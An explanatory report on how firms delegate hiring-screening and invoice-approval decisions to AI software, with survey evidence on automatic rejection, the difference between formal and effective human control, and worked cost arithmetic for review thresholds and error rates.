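# Human control and AI decisions in hiring and invoice processing: where firms give up oversight and what errors follow

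## How hiring and invoice processing work, and what it means to delegate a decision

Firms receive large numbers of job applications and supplier invoices, and someone has to read each one and decide what happens next. In hiring, the decision is whether an applicant goes forward. In accounts payable, the department that receives, checks, approves and pays suppliers' invoices, the decision is whether to pay. Software has long helped with the reading. Newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI), often a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained on vast amounts of text. An LLM can extract facts from a document with no fixed layout, and it can just as easily produce a score or a recommendation, so a firm that buys software to read documents may end up using it to make decisions.

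### The path of an application

Most applicants drop out before any interview. In the hiring records behind *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), an average posting attracted 233 applicants. About 36 passed the first screening, about 7 passed the first interview, and about 2 received offers. Of the roughly 231 applicants who got no offer, about 197 (85%) were eliminated at the first screening.

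Applicants start with an online form, which may open with yes/no questions that can end the application immediately. *Key findings* on automated recruitment (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes employers using these "kill questions" to remove people they could not employ, such as those without the right to work in the country. In Oracle's recruiting software, according to the help page *Disqualification Question*, an administrator writes the questions and the system attaches them to every matching job. The recruiter who runs the vacancy can't add, edit or remove them.

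An employer can also set a minimum score across several questions, as SAP's *How Pre-Screening Questions Feature Works in Recruiting Module* describes. Suppose three questions carry weights of 40, 30 and 10. An applicant who answers the first and third correctly earns 50 points out of 80, a rating of 62.5. If the required score is 65, the system automatically disqualifies the applicant.

Software then parses each remaining applicant's résumé, turning a free-form document into fields such as employers, job titles and dates. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe the next steps in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The system converts the résumé and the job description into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the text. It then measures how similar the two vectors are, often with cosine similarity. To calculate this, it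 multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' geometric lengths. A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction. Some systems skip this comparison and have an LLM rate the applicant directly. Either way, the software ranks the applicants and gives recruiters a shortlist.

Older tools count keywords instead. *Better Together* (2025) describes a conventional process in which recruiters see a keyword-based score next to each application and follow no fixed rule in using it. The length of their shortlist depends on how many interview slots are open, so a ranking can work as a cutoff. If there are 36 slots and the recruiter follows the ranking, the 37th candidate doesn't get an interview, however qualified. A hiring manager, often from the team with the vacancy, then interviews the shortlisted candidates and passes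 or fails them, commonly over several rounds, and the firm makes offers to the few who remain. Some employers now add an interview run by AI before the recruiter looks at anything, so the recruiter also has an interview report to read.

### The path of an invoice

An invoice arrives by post, by email, through a supplier portal or as a structured electronic file. If it is a scan, optical character recognition turns the image into text, and a model then picks out the fields. *Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical set: invoice number, issue and due dates, the seller's name and address, tax, total, and line items. Extraction systems can give each field a confidence score, which estimates how likely the value is to be right. A person reviews the fields that score below a threshold, and the rest pass without review.

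Next, according to IBM's *What is automated invoice processing?*, the system checks the supplier's tax number and bank details against the firm's records, looks for duplicates, and matches the invoice against other documents. A two-way match compares the invoice with the purchase order, and a three-way match also compares it with the record of goods received.

Suppose a manufacturer orders 12 pumps at $950 each. The supplier delivers 10 but bills for 12, a total of $11,400. A two-way match approves the invoice because it agrees with the purchase order. A three-way match also checks the receiving record, which shows 10 pumps, so the firm avoids paying $1,900 for goods it doesn't have.

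An invoice that fails a check becomes an exception, and the system sets it aside for someone to sort out. IBM acknowledges that too many exceptions can overwhelm a team and push it back to manual work, so firms are under constant pressure to loosen the checks or automate the sorting. Invoices that pass need an account code, which records the type of spending, and then approval, often from a manager in the team that made the purchase. After approval, the system schedules the payment. Accountants call it straight-through processing when no person handles an invoice between its arrival and its posting or approval.

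Firms also use separation of duties, which means that no single person can create a supplier, approve that supplier's invoice and release the money. Fraud then takes at least two people, and an honest mistake has to get past a second person. A single system with permission to do all three tasks removes that protection, even if several employees have accounts on it.

### Four stages at which software can act

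*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. A firm can automate each one to a different degree, so calling a whole workflow "automated" is imprecise. The table places the steps of hiring and invoice processing in this scheme.

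| Stage | Job application | Supplier invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting information | Collecting the form; parsing the résumé; transcribing an interview | Receiving the invoice; reading its fields |
| Analysing or scoring it | Measuring the match with the job; ranking applicants; scoring interview answers | Checking the supplier; looking for duplicates; running the three-way match; suggesting an account code |
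| Choosing an outcome | Applying a disqualifying question; settling the shortlist; passing or failing an interview; deciding on an offer | Settling the account code; holding an exception; approving or refusing the invoice |
| Carrying it out | Changing the applicant's status; sending the rejection, invitation or offer | Posting to the ledger; releasing the payment |

Parasuraman and colleagues also describe ten levels of automation for choosing an outcome. Around the middle, the computer suggests one option and carries it out if a person approves. One level higher, it carries the option out unless a person objects within a limited time. The two can look identical on an organisation chart, but if the employee is distracted, the computer's choices go ahead only at the higher level.

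Disqualifying questions are hard to classify. The ICO holds that their result is not a "decision" in the legal sense, because software that enforces a static rule hasn't considered or evaluated anything about the applicant. That seems reasonable for a question about the right to work. In the four-stage scheme, though, the software still chooses the outcome, and the human judgement was exercised earlier, by whoever wrote the question. The ICO's position is also harder to defend for a minimum score, because adding up weighted answers looks much like evaluation. If someone edits the questions after people have applied, SAP's software offers to apply the change to existing applicants, and clicking "Yes" changes their ratings and status.

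### Why correct reading doesn't make a correct decision

Software could read every character on the pump invoice correctly, and paying it in full would still be a mistake. Likewise, if a fraudster has replaced the supplier's bank account number on an invoice, software that reads it perfectly will extract the fraudster's number. Only a check against something outside the document, such as the supplier's existing record or a phone call, can reveal the problem.

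Résumé screening can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an advertisement for an accounts payable specialist asks for five years of relevant experience, and one applicant has spent 24 months in purchasing and then 56 months as an accounts payable clerk. The parser gets every date right. If the firm counts only the clerk's job, the applicant is four months short and a 60-month filter removes them, although someone who used to write purchase orders may be unusually good at matching invoices to orders. If the firm counts all work, the applicant passes with 80 months, but so would someone who had spent 80 months as a hotel bartender. The problem is the word "relevant", which somebody has to interpret before any counting can start.

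Parsing products do contain such counts, and employers can act on them directly. RChilli's *Extracted Experience Sections* explains that the company's parser works out months of experience from the start and end dates of each job, and that customers can use the resulting field to filter candidates. Textkernel's *Class ExperienceSummary*, the technical documentation for another parser, lists fields that go well past arithmetic:

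- A management score, which rests on the wording of job titles and ignores the description of the work. A "coordinator" who ran a department of thirty may therefore score below a "manager" who ran nobody.
- A field for "abnormal findings" about a career, for instance a management post in the past but not in the current job.
- An index from 0 to 100 for whether the candidate is likelier to have had, and to want, temporary work or a permanent full-time job.

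The last of these is a prediction about what a person wants. It enters the recruiter's database in the same record as the number of months worked, and the format doesn't show that it is a guess.

On invoices, the expense category plays this role. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) calls the choice of account code "a nuanced accounting task that requires specialised skills", and says financial reporting and tax compliance depend on it. If the pumps replace worn-out parts, their cost may count as a repair, which a US firm can deduct from its taxable income straight away. If they improve the plant, the firm may have to treat them as a capital cost and spread the deduction over years. The IRS, the US tax authority, says that telling the two apart generally means examining all of the taxpayer's particular facts, and that its earlier standards were subjective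 enough to cause years of dispute. Most of those facts aren't on the invoice. A model that fills in "repairs" has therefore made an accounting judgement, even if the screen shows it in the same way as the invoice date.

### Two ways to be wrong

A firm can make two kinds of error in hiring and invoice processing. In a wrong acceptance, it advances an unsuitable candidate or approves an invoice it should not pay. In a wrong rejection, it turns down a suitable candidate, or holds or refuses a valid invoice.

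The four resulting errors differ in how easily they are caught. A supplier whose valid invoice goes unpaid will usually call to ask about it. A suitable applicant who gets a form rejection usually can't tell that anything went wrong, and the employer never sees how that person would have done in the job. An unsuitable candidate who advances still has to get through interviews. A wrongly paid invoice may come to light in an audit, or never. A firm can calculate how a threshold trades one error against the other, but the harm each error does depends on details like these.

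The term "false positive" can mean different errors in hiring and invoice processing. It refers to a case in which a system wrongly reports finding what it was designed to find. A hiring tool is usually designed to find good candidates, so its false positive is an unsuitable person who advances, which is a wrong acceptance. An invoice check is usually designed to find problems, so its false positive is a valid invoice that gets flagged, which is a wrong rejection if the firm then holds it. The meaning can also reverse within one task. A résumé parser that flags "abnormal" careers produces a false positive when it flags an ordinary one. Yashwant and colleagues avoid this confusion by using a name that describes the error. They list the "false auto-approval rate" among the measures that a business should track, alongside the share of invoices that go straight through and the share that people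 review.

### Formal control and effective control

Nearly every firm can name a person who is officially in charge. In the hiring pipeline that Punzi and colleagues describe, for example, human resources staff keep the final decision for the sake of accountability and legal compliance. This is formal control, which means that the rules assign the decision to a person. Effective control also requires that the person have the power, time and information to change the outcome of a case before it takes effect.

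The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, another part of its 2026 report, draws the legal line in much the same place. The test is whether someone can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. In one case study, a manager sees each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button each time. The manager could have read the red candidates' answers, so a description of the manager's powers would not have revealed the problem.

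Employers sometimes reply that their managers or psychologists helped to configure the scoring model. The ICO doesn't count this as human involvement in a decision, because configuration happens long before anyone applies and can't change an individual result. That seems right, since good design may well produce better scores overall but doesn't help an applicant whose score is wrong.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight requires monitoring and intervention, and that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the means to act on it. They warn that giving people responsibility without the means creates an illusion of human control. A recruiter who is accountable for a vacancy but can't change its disqualifying questions is at least partly in this position.

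A firm has delegated a decision to AI when the AI's output settles the outcome in most cases, regardless of who is formally responsible for it. Managers can do this without noticing. Most of the 37 employers in the ICO's *Introduction* to the report thought they were unlikely to be making automated decisions, but the regulator concluded that 16 of them probably were.

The two tasks also tend to leave different cases unexamined. A busy recruiter reads the applications that the software ranks highly, so the error most likely to go unnoticed is a low score for a good applicant. An accounts payable clerk spends the day on exceptions, the invoices that the software has stopped, and is most likely to miss a bad invoice that passes every check, such as a bill for ten pumps when a loading dock worker counted nine but typed ten.

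## Where firms let the AI decide: surveys and interviews

Between 6% and 71% of employers let AI reject applicants with little or no human review, depending on the survey. Much of the spread comes from how the questions are worded and what respondents count as AI or as review. Interviews with recruiters help explain the spread, since some recruiters hand decisions to software while believing they still make them.

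### How many employers use AI to hire

SHRM, a professional body for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% worked in organisations that used AI somewhere in HR, and 27% in organisations that used it for recruiting. Of the largest organisations, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones.

Online polls of hiring managers give much higher figures. In the March 2026 poll behind MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 73% of respondents said they use AI in hiring decisions. Bramwell (2026), in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, reports that 79% of managers in a poll for the résumé site Resume Genius use it somewhere in hiring. *AI Impact on Hiring 2026*, based on a June poll for the same site, gives 87%. Between these two polls, the share using AI to screen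 résumés rose from 35% to 58%. Employers probably didn't change that much in a few months. The June poll also included members of hiring teams who weren't managers, and its write-up gives the sample size as 1,500 in one place and 1,000 in another.

MyPerfectResume and Resume Genius sell résumé help to job seekers who fear being screened out by AI, so they have a reason to report high adoption. SHRM does too, because its products include an AI credential for HR staff. But its figure is the lowest, so 27% looks like the safer guess for recruiting. Applicants probably encounter AI more often than 27% suggests, because large employers use it more and attract far more applications. Google alone received over 3 million in 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025).

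### What employers say about automatic rejection

Three polls asked whether the software can turn people down by itself:

- For Resume Builder's *7 in 10 Companies Will Use AI in the Hiring Process*, 948 business leaders answered in October 2024. In their companies, 21% let AI reject candidates at every stage without human review, and 50% let it do so only at résumé screening. The remaining 29% kept human oversight of every rejection.
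- In Resume Genius' *Hiring Insights Report* (2026), 6% of hiring managers said AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Another 19% said AI screens out some candidates using rules set by humans, 32% that it ranks or recommends while humans make all final hiring decisions, and 22% that it does only administrative work.
- MyPerfectResume found 65% saying that AI automatically rejects some applicants before a person sees them. Only 5% said it rejects nobody, and 14% said it rejects more than half.

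The polling platform Pollfish ran all three polls, and the two from 2026 each questioned about 1,000 people involved in hiring in the US. Some of the gap between 6% and 65% must come from the wording of the questions. If an employer's software removes everyone with less than five years' experience, its hiring manager could truthfully answer in one poll that AI follows rules set by humans and in the other that AI rejects applicants automatically.

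Even added together, the 19% and the 6% make only 25%. The shares for the four Resume Genius answers add up to exactly the 79% who use AI, so each respondent seems to have picked only one. A manager whose software both ranks and rejects applicants may well have picked the answer in which humans make all final hiring decisions. That answer is true in a narrow sense, because a person can make the final decision about who gets the job after software has eliminated 200 other applicants.

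Survey respondents may mean different things by "human in the loop", a phrase for a person taking part in an automated process. One may use it for a recruiter who reads every application, another for a recruiter who reads only those the software passed, and a third for whoever wrote the screening rule. The UK regulator found that some employers were probably automating decisions without realising it, which suggests that honest respondents can understate how much they delegate.

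Automatic rejection also predates the current wave of AI. In a 2022 SHRM survey, 64% of HR professionals said their automation or AI tools automatically filter out unqualified applicants.

### Two much-repeated figures

The claim that about 80% of employers with AI hiring tools reject nobody without human review comes from a misreading of the Resume Builder poll. The researcher Kyra Wilson gives that figure for "one survey" in a 2025 University of Washington news release. It is based on a number in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues on how biased AI recommendations affect people who screen résumés. They write, citing Resume Builder, that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

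But those 21% are the companies that let AI reject people at *every* stage. Another 50% let AI reject people at résumé screening, where most applicants drop out, and subtracting only the 21% from 100 counts that 50% as having a person check every case. The correct figure is 29%. SHRM's *AI Hiring Why Transparency Matters More Than Ever* correctly cites the same poll as finding that 71% let AI reject candidates without human oversight.

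Wilson uses the 80% figure to argue that AI advice followed by a human decision is the dominant arrangement in hiring. The poll doesn't support that claim, though the experiment's results don't depend on it. The poll isn't strong evidence for the opposite either, because a résumé site commissioned it and respondents themselves attested that they knew how their company hires.

The claim that over 90% of employers use automated screening has gone through more intermediate sources. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) attributes it to a 2025 World Economic Forum article, which presents an AI interviewer made by the company micro1. The claim probably comes from a survey by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, because the wording is nearly identical. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) describes that survey, which covered more than 2,250 executives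 in the US, the UK and Germany in January and February 2020.

The survey asked about recruitment management systems, which help employers advertise jobs and sort applicants. Across the three countries, 63% of employers had one, as did 75% of those in the US. For middle-skill jobs, 94% used the system to filter or rank candidates at the start, and 92% did so for high-skill jobs. The question about filtering and ranking appears to have gone only to employers that had a system. If so, about 59% of all employers (0.63 × 0.94) filtered or ranked middle-skill candidates this way. The US figure was about 70%, assuming that American users resembled the rest.

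The question also covered either filtering or ranking applicants, so an employer that only sorted them by years of experience counted. Fuller and colleagues describe these systems as powered by AI, but the question wasn't about AI. An employer with only a simple rule about college degrees could have answered yes.

### Filters, rankings and vendors' settings

An employer can give up control of rejections without deciding to automate them. In the same survey, 48% of employers filtered out middle-skill candidates who had been out of work for more than six months. The software rejects these candidates even if they were ill, cared for a relative or moved with a spouse in the military, and no recruiter sees the application. Most employers knew that their process screens out qualified candidates who don't match the exact criteria, with 88% agreeing for high-skill jobs and 94% for middle-skill jobs.

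Firms may not have reconsidered those criteria for years. For middle-skill jobs, 72% of employers reused the old job posting or changed it slightly. Yet 47% of business leaders said that half or fewer of their middle-skill hires met every requirement they had listed. Evidently these employers will overlook a missing requirement in someone they have met, but a filter that includes that requirement will reject every applicant who lacks it.

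Rankings are harder to study, because who is deciding depends on how far down the list anybody reads. Pollsters asked whether software ranks applicants, but none of them asked about that. The number of applications gives some idea of the pressure on recruiters. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internships, according to the World Economic Forum. At one minute each, reading them all would take one person more than two and a half years of full-time work. An ordinary posting with 233 applicants would take under four hours, but a recruiter with 20 such vacancies would need about two weeks. If that recruiter opens only the top 50 applications for each job, the other 183 are rejected because of their ranking.

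Sometimes the vendor makes the important choices. Smith interviewed researchers who had studied 4 million applications screened by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through short computer games. Its models learn from the employer's current staff in the role which applicants to recommend. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, has the impression that firms often don't fully know how their filters change the pool of applicants, and thinks buyers tend to accept a vendor's audit without question. Bana advises firms to let a random subset of applicants past the filter and see how they do, which would reveal wrong rejections.

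That is only an expert's impression, but SHRM's survey is consistent with it. IT, legal and cross-functional teams usually lead the introduction of AI, and 52% of organisations don't involve HR in their overall AI strategy. Among HR professionals, 56% said they don't formally measure whether their AI investments succeed. An employer in that position has little basis for changing the product's default settings.

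### How recruiters describe their own control

Polls are bad at detecting recommendations that people accept by default, because those people think they are making the decision themselves. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, came closer to detecting them by interviewing 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. They messaged 560 people, mostly found through active job advertisements on LinkedIn, and 19 of them took part. The other three came through an acquaintance and referrals. In interviews of about an hour, the researchers asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire, which makes it harder to answer in generalities. They then coded the transcripts for themes. All participants had to have used generative AI in hiring, so the study can't show how common the practices they described are.

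Many of the recruiters hadn't really chosen the tools. One said the company had set a goal for the following year of using AI to be more productive, and another said "the company is asking us to use it". Others feared falling behind competitors. SHRM's survey suggests that this fear is often misplaced. About a third of HR professionals whose organisations already use AI believe they are well behind, yet 31% of the whole sample work in organisations with no plans to adopt it. Recruiters also described an arms race in which applicants use AI to send more and better-polished applications, and recruiters turn to AI to cope with them.

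Almost all the recruiters felt in charge, and one said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" But some described checking the AI's decisions little or not at all. A senior recruiter screened applicants with an AI agent, a program that carries out several steps by itself. It approved about 15% of them, and she said she could "almost blindly" move those to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did what she told it. Another recruiter saw no need to double-check the applicants her filter removed.

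These recruiters have formal control through responsibility and instructions, but effective control would require them to look at individual cases, which they say they don't do. In both examples, the software now decides in practice who advances.

Surati and colleagues argue more broadly that AI has become an "invisible architect" of hiring because it writes the job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics and summarises the interviews. One recruiter, who passed AI summaries to the hiring manager, said that people very rarely go back to the transcript. A recruitment director described a team that used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. The seventh item did not belong in the rubric, the interviewers had asked nothing about it, and the candidate rankings were worse as a result.

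This influences the decision without delegating it. A manager who reads a summary can still reach a different conclusion, and recruiters worked from bad rubrics long before AI. The bot that picks the 15% is a much clearer case of delegation.

Reported time savings varied widely. One participant put them at 60% of the day, and the senior recruiter with the AI agent said it helped "massively". Others spent the time they saved on writing long prompts, correcting the output or finding out whether an applicant was a real person. One said that nobody's placement numbers had "gone through the roof". Surati and colleagues conclude that the gains were marginal overall, but this is their interpretation of mixed accounts, and nobody measured the time saved.

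Results from larger surveys are also mixed. In SHRM's survey, 87% of HR professionals said AI had made them at least slightly more efficient, but 50% saw no improvement in their decisions. In a survey by the staffing company ManpowerGroup and the research firm Everest Group, reported by the trade news site HR Dive, nearly 4 in 10 organisations saw a significant effect on efficiency, and fewer than 5% saw "transformational" results on any key measure.

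Several recruiters thought they were losing skills. One who used ChatGPT to write screening questions about unfamiliar technologies compared it to reading from a prompter, and said proper training would have taught her far more. A recruiter with a year's experience was trying to become less dependent on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. A chief executive no longer wanted to read résumés by hand. Some people also gained skills, such as a recruiter who learned to write Excel formulas from ChatGPT's explanations. The study didn't test the same people before and after, so it can't establish that skills declined. The worry is still serious for oversight, because a reviewer who can no longer assess a résumé unaided can't tell when the software has got one wrong.

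The recruiters' efforts to take back control may also cause errors. Some had come to distrust résumés that matched the job too well or contained words in bold, and relied on gut instinct instead. They could therefore reject a suitable applicant for following the standard advice to tailor a résumé.

### What finance teams hand over

In a public summary of its report *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, the research and advisory firm Forrester lists three accounts payable tasks that AI agents now perform with little human involvement. The first is capturing invoice data, which Forrester says already runs unattended at many organisations. The second is invoice matching, including difficult cases such as partial deliveries and service contracts. The third is handling exceptions, where an agent identifies the problem, proposes a solution based on how the company using it settled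 earlier cases, and sends only the truly ambiguous cases to a person for approval.

Exception handling is the biggest step of the three, because settling an exception often means deciding whether to pay. Exceptions are also the invoices that clerks look at. If a firm's clerks have usually approved freight charges that weren't on the purchase order, an agent that learns from past outcomes will propose paying such charges, whether or not the clerks were right. Forrester rates fraud and risk management as less mature, so a firm could easily remove the clerk who might have noticed something odd before it has a good replacement.

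Forrester's summary gives no percentages, and the firm sells advice to companies that buy this software, but it does warn that "agentic branding is widespread, but real autonomy is not". A firm's touchless rate, the share of invoices it processes straight through, would be more concrete, but firms define it differently. Some count an invoice as touchless once the software has posted it to the ledger, even if a manager approves the payment later. Others count only invoices that nobody approved by hand, so two firms could both report 80% and have delegated very different decisions.

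### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a briefing from a research centre at the MIT Sloan School of Management, offers a method for choosing which decisions to hand over to AI. It draws on 29 interviews (30 elsewhere in the briefing) with 27 executives at nine companies in 2025 and 2026. The method sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how much damage a mistake does and how hard it is to reverse).

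| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts, and a process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within limits that people set, and people handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI define the problem together, and people monitor the results |
| Strategic | High | High | People lead, and AI gathers information and analyses options |

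The briefing places neither résumé screening nor invoice approval in this matrix. Its nearest example, which it classes as consequential, is a financial reconciliation agent at One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company. The company made its chief financial officer accountable for the agent's results.

Invoice approval fits the matrix fairly well. Once the three-way match shows that a supplier delivered 10 pumps and billed for 12, there is little ambiguity about what the firm owes. If the software pays for all 12, the firm overpays by $1,900 but can ask a supplier it knows for a credit, so the decision is close to routine. If the same invoice carries a new bank account number, the decision is consequential because the firm could lose the whole $11,400 to a fraudster and never recover it. A sensible limit would be to pay nothing to a changed account until a person has phoned the supplier.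 Choosing the account code is more ambiguous than either decision, so a firm should place each step of an approval in the matrix separately.

Screening is harder to classify. Whether an applicant has "relevant" experience is clearly ambiguous, but the risk depends on whose loss counts. MIT CISR describes high risk as significant financial, operational or reputational impact, which most naturally means impact on the company. Turning down one suitable applicant out of 233 does the company little harm if the next one is nearly as good. On that view, screening counts as exploratory work, where people can let the AI try things because they can fix its mistakes before any harm follows. But a mistaken rejection that nobody sees doesn't get fixed, and the applicant loses a chance at a job.

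If the applicant's loss counts, screening is a strategic decision and people should lead it. The briefing tells companies to be explicit about who bears the consequences, so a careful manager could reach the same answer, but one who considers only the firm's costs could miss it. The firm's own risk also rises when the software repeats a mistake across thousands of applications, because a pattern of rejections can support a discrimination claim that no single rejection would.

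## The trade-off between error types and consistency

Software that scores invoices or applicants needs a threshold, and moving it trades one kind of error for the other. If a firm flags more invoices for review, it pays fewer faulty ones but delays more valid ones. Only a score that better separates faulty from valid invoices can reduce both errors. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how good the reviewers are. Consistent decisions are not necessarily accurate, because software can treat similar cases alike and repeat the same error in all of them.

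### One invoice flag at two settings

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 invoices, of which 200 are faulty. Paying a faulty invoice costs $2,000 on average, and a clerk's review costs $15. The software flags suspicious invoices for review, and the firm pays the rest automatically.

At a loose setting, the flag catches 90% of the faulty invoices and stops 5% of the valid ones. It misses 20 faulty invoices, and clerks review 670 (180 faulty and 490 valid). At a strict setting, which requires stronger grounds for suspicion, the flag catches 70% of the faulty invoices and stops 1% of the valid ones. It misses 60 faulty invoices, and clerks review 238 (140 faulty and 98 valid).

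| | Loose flag | Strict flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviews | $10,050 | $3,570 |
| Faulty invoices paid if reviewers are perfect | 20 | 60 |
| Total cost if reviewers are perfect | $50,050 | $123,570 |
| Faulty invoices paid if reviewers spot half the faults | 110 | 130 |
| Total cost if reviewers spot half the faults | $230,050 | $263,570 |

The loose flag is cheaper whether reviewers catch every fault or only half of them, but the quality of the reviewing affects costs more than the flag setting does. With perfect reviewers, choosing the loose flag saves $73,520. Replacing those reviewers with people who catch half the faults raises costs by $180,000.

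These totals leave out the cost of delay. The loose flag holds up 392 more valid invoices than the strict flag, and the firm may owe late fees or lose early-payment discounts on some of them. The strict flag becomes the better choice if each delay costs more than about $188 with perfect reviewers, or about $86 with reviewers who spot half the faults.

The totals are also correct only if clerks are as careful with 670 invoices as with 238. Suppose they spot 90% of the faults in the smaller batch but only 60% in the larger one. The strict flag then costs $151,570 and the loose one $194,050, so a firm that loosens its flag without adding clerks could be worse off.

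### When a review is worth its cost

The same reasoning works for a single invoice. Let p be the chance that it is faulty, L the loss if the firm pays it, d the chance that the reviewer spots the fault, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the firm spends c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, because the reviewer misses some faults. The review is cheaper when

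c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L, which simplifies to **p × L × d > c**.

The firm should review any invoice whose chance of a fault exceeds 15 ÷ 2,000, or 0.75%, if the reviewer catches every fault. The cutoff doubles to 1.5% if the reviewer catches only half of them.

A manager who looks only at the average error rate can review too few invoices. The strict flag leaves 432 invoices unreviewed that the loose flag would have stopped, and about 9% of them are faulty. Reviewing one of them costs $15 and prevents an expected loss of about $185. Across all 9,762 unreviewed invoices, however, only 60 are faulty, or about 0.6%, which is below the 0.75% at which a review breaks even.

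To find the errors that flagging misses, the firm has to check some of the invoices it didn't flag. Even if those invoices contain no errors, the sample must be large to show that the error rate is low. The firm would need 398 error-free invoices to be 95% confident that the true error rate among unflagged invoices is below 0.75%, according to a formula in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026). It would need more if many came from the same supplier, because their errors probably have a common cause.

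Lonkar also derives a version of the review rule in which reviewers leave errors in a fixed share of the items they check. If that share is 1%, a review pays for itself only when the chance of an error exceeds 1.75%, the 1% plus the earlier 0.75%. Either version implies that one threshold can't suit every field on an invoice. A $15 review that corrects every error pays for itself above about a 0.13% chance of error if a wrong bank account number could lose the firm $11,400, but only above 30% if a wrong due date costs $50.

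The cost of a review includes the clerk's wages and the delay to other cases in the queue. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), this delay raises the minimum risk at which a review is worthwhile. If each review causes delays elsewhere that cost $25, the cutoff in the example rises from 0.75% to 2%.

A firm with limited reviewing time should start with the cases where a review saves the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that extra review capacity then brings diminishing returns. In the invoice example, the first 238 reviews cover 140 faulty invoices, and the next 432 cover only 40.

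AI systems can do this arithmetic too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers had a language model review AI-written drafts and told it that looking up a fact took 3 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The model switched from checking almost nothing to checking almost everything near that point. It rarely made a partial check, even though partial checks had some value. The experiment tested only one model and provides no direct evidence of how people review.

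In hiring, the right threshold again depends on whose loss counts. If nobody reviews the software's choice, a firm that wants the lowest expected cost should advance an applicant when the chance that they are suitable exceeds

cost of a wrong acceptance ÷ (cost of a wrong acceptance + cost of a wrong rejection).

Suppose a wasted interview costs a firm $300 and losing a suitable applicant costs it $100. Under the standard threshold used in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), the firm should advance only applicants who are at least 75% likely to be suitable. If including the applicant's own loss raises the cost of a wrong rejection to $900, the threshold falls to 25%, even though the software and its scores are the same.

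In some systems, software accepts cases that score above one threshold, rejects those that score below a lower one, and leaves the rest for people to review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proves that, to get the most decisions right with a fixed amount of reviewing, people should take the cases whose probability of meriting acceptance is closest to 50%. The proof assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that reviewers make no mistakes, and it counts both kinds of error equally. An employer that cares more about wrong rejections should extend human review to lower-scoring applicants.

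### The errors that remain after review

Reviewers miss some errors and add others. Lonkar recommends recording four outcomes: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, changes an output that was right, or passes an unclear case to someone else. Leaving the unclear cases aside, the error rate after review is

**e(1 − rd) + (1 − e)rw**

Here e is the AI's error rate, r is the share of cases that people review, and d is again the chance that a reviewer spots an error, and here also corrects it. The rate of wrong overrides, w, is the chance that a reviewer changes a correct output. The part before the plus sign is the AI's errors that remain, and the part after it is the errors that reviewers add.

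Suppose the AI is wrong about 5% of applicants. Recruiters review everyone, correct half of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct results. The final error rate is 2.5% + 1.9% = 4.4%, a small improvement for a lot of work. If the vendor then cuts the AI's error rate to 2%, the final error rate with the same recruiters is 1% + 1.96% = 2.96%, so the firm would make fewer mistakes without them. Review reduces errors only when e × d > (1 − e) × w, where e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of its errors that reviewers correct and w is the share of its correct results that they wrongly override. This condition doesn't depend on the share of cases reviewed, so when it isn't met, having the same people review more cases adds errors.

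The accuracy reviewers need to break even can be high. In the environmental case study in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, the theoretical break-even accuracy was about 93%, and the measured value was between 90% and 95%.

Counting errors is still a crude test, because some errors cost more than others. At the 2% error rate, clerks who reviewed all 10,000 invoices would catch 100 faulty ones and wrongly refuse 196 valid ones. This would increase the total number of mistakes, but the firm might well save money.

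The formula also assumes that people review a random selection of cases, but a useful flag catches many more errors than random selection would. To find the error rate among unreviewed cases, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) multiplies the overall error rate by the share of errors that the selection misses, then divides by the share of cases left unreviewed. For the loose flag, that is 2% × 10% ÷ 93.3%, or about 0.2%. If clerks had instead reviewed 670 invoices chosen at random, about 2% of the rest would still be faulty.

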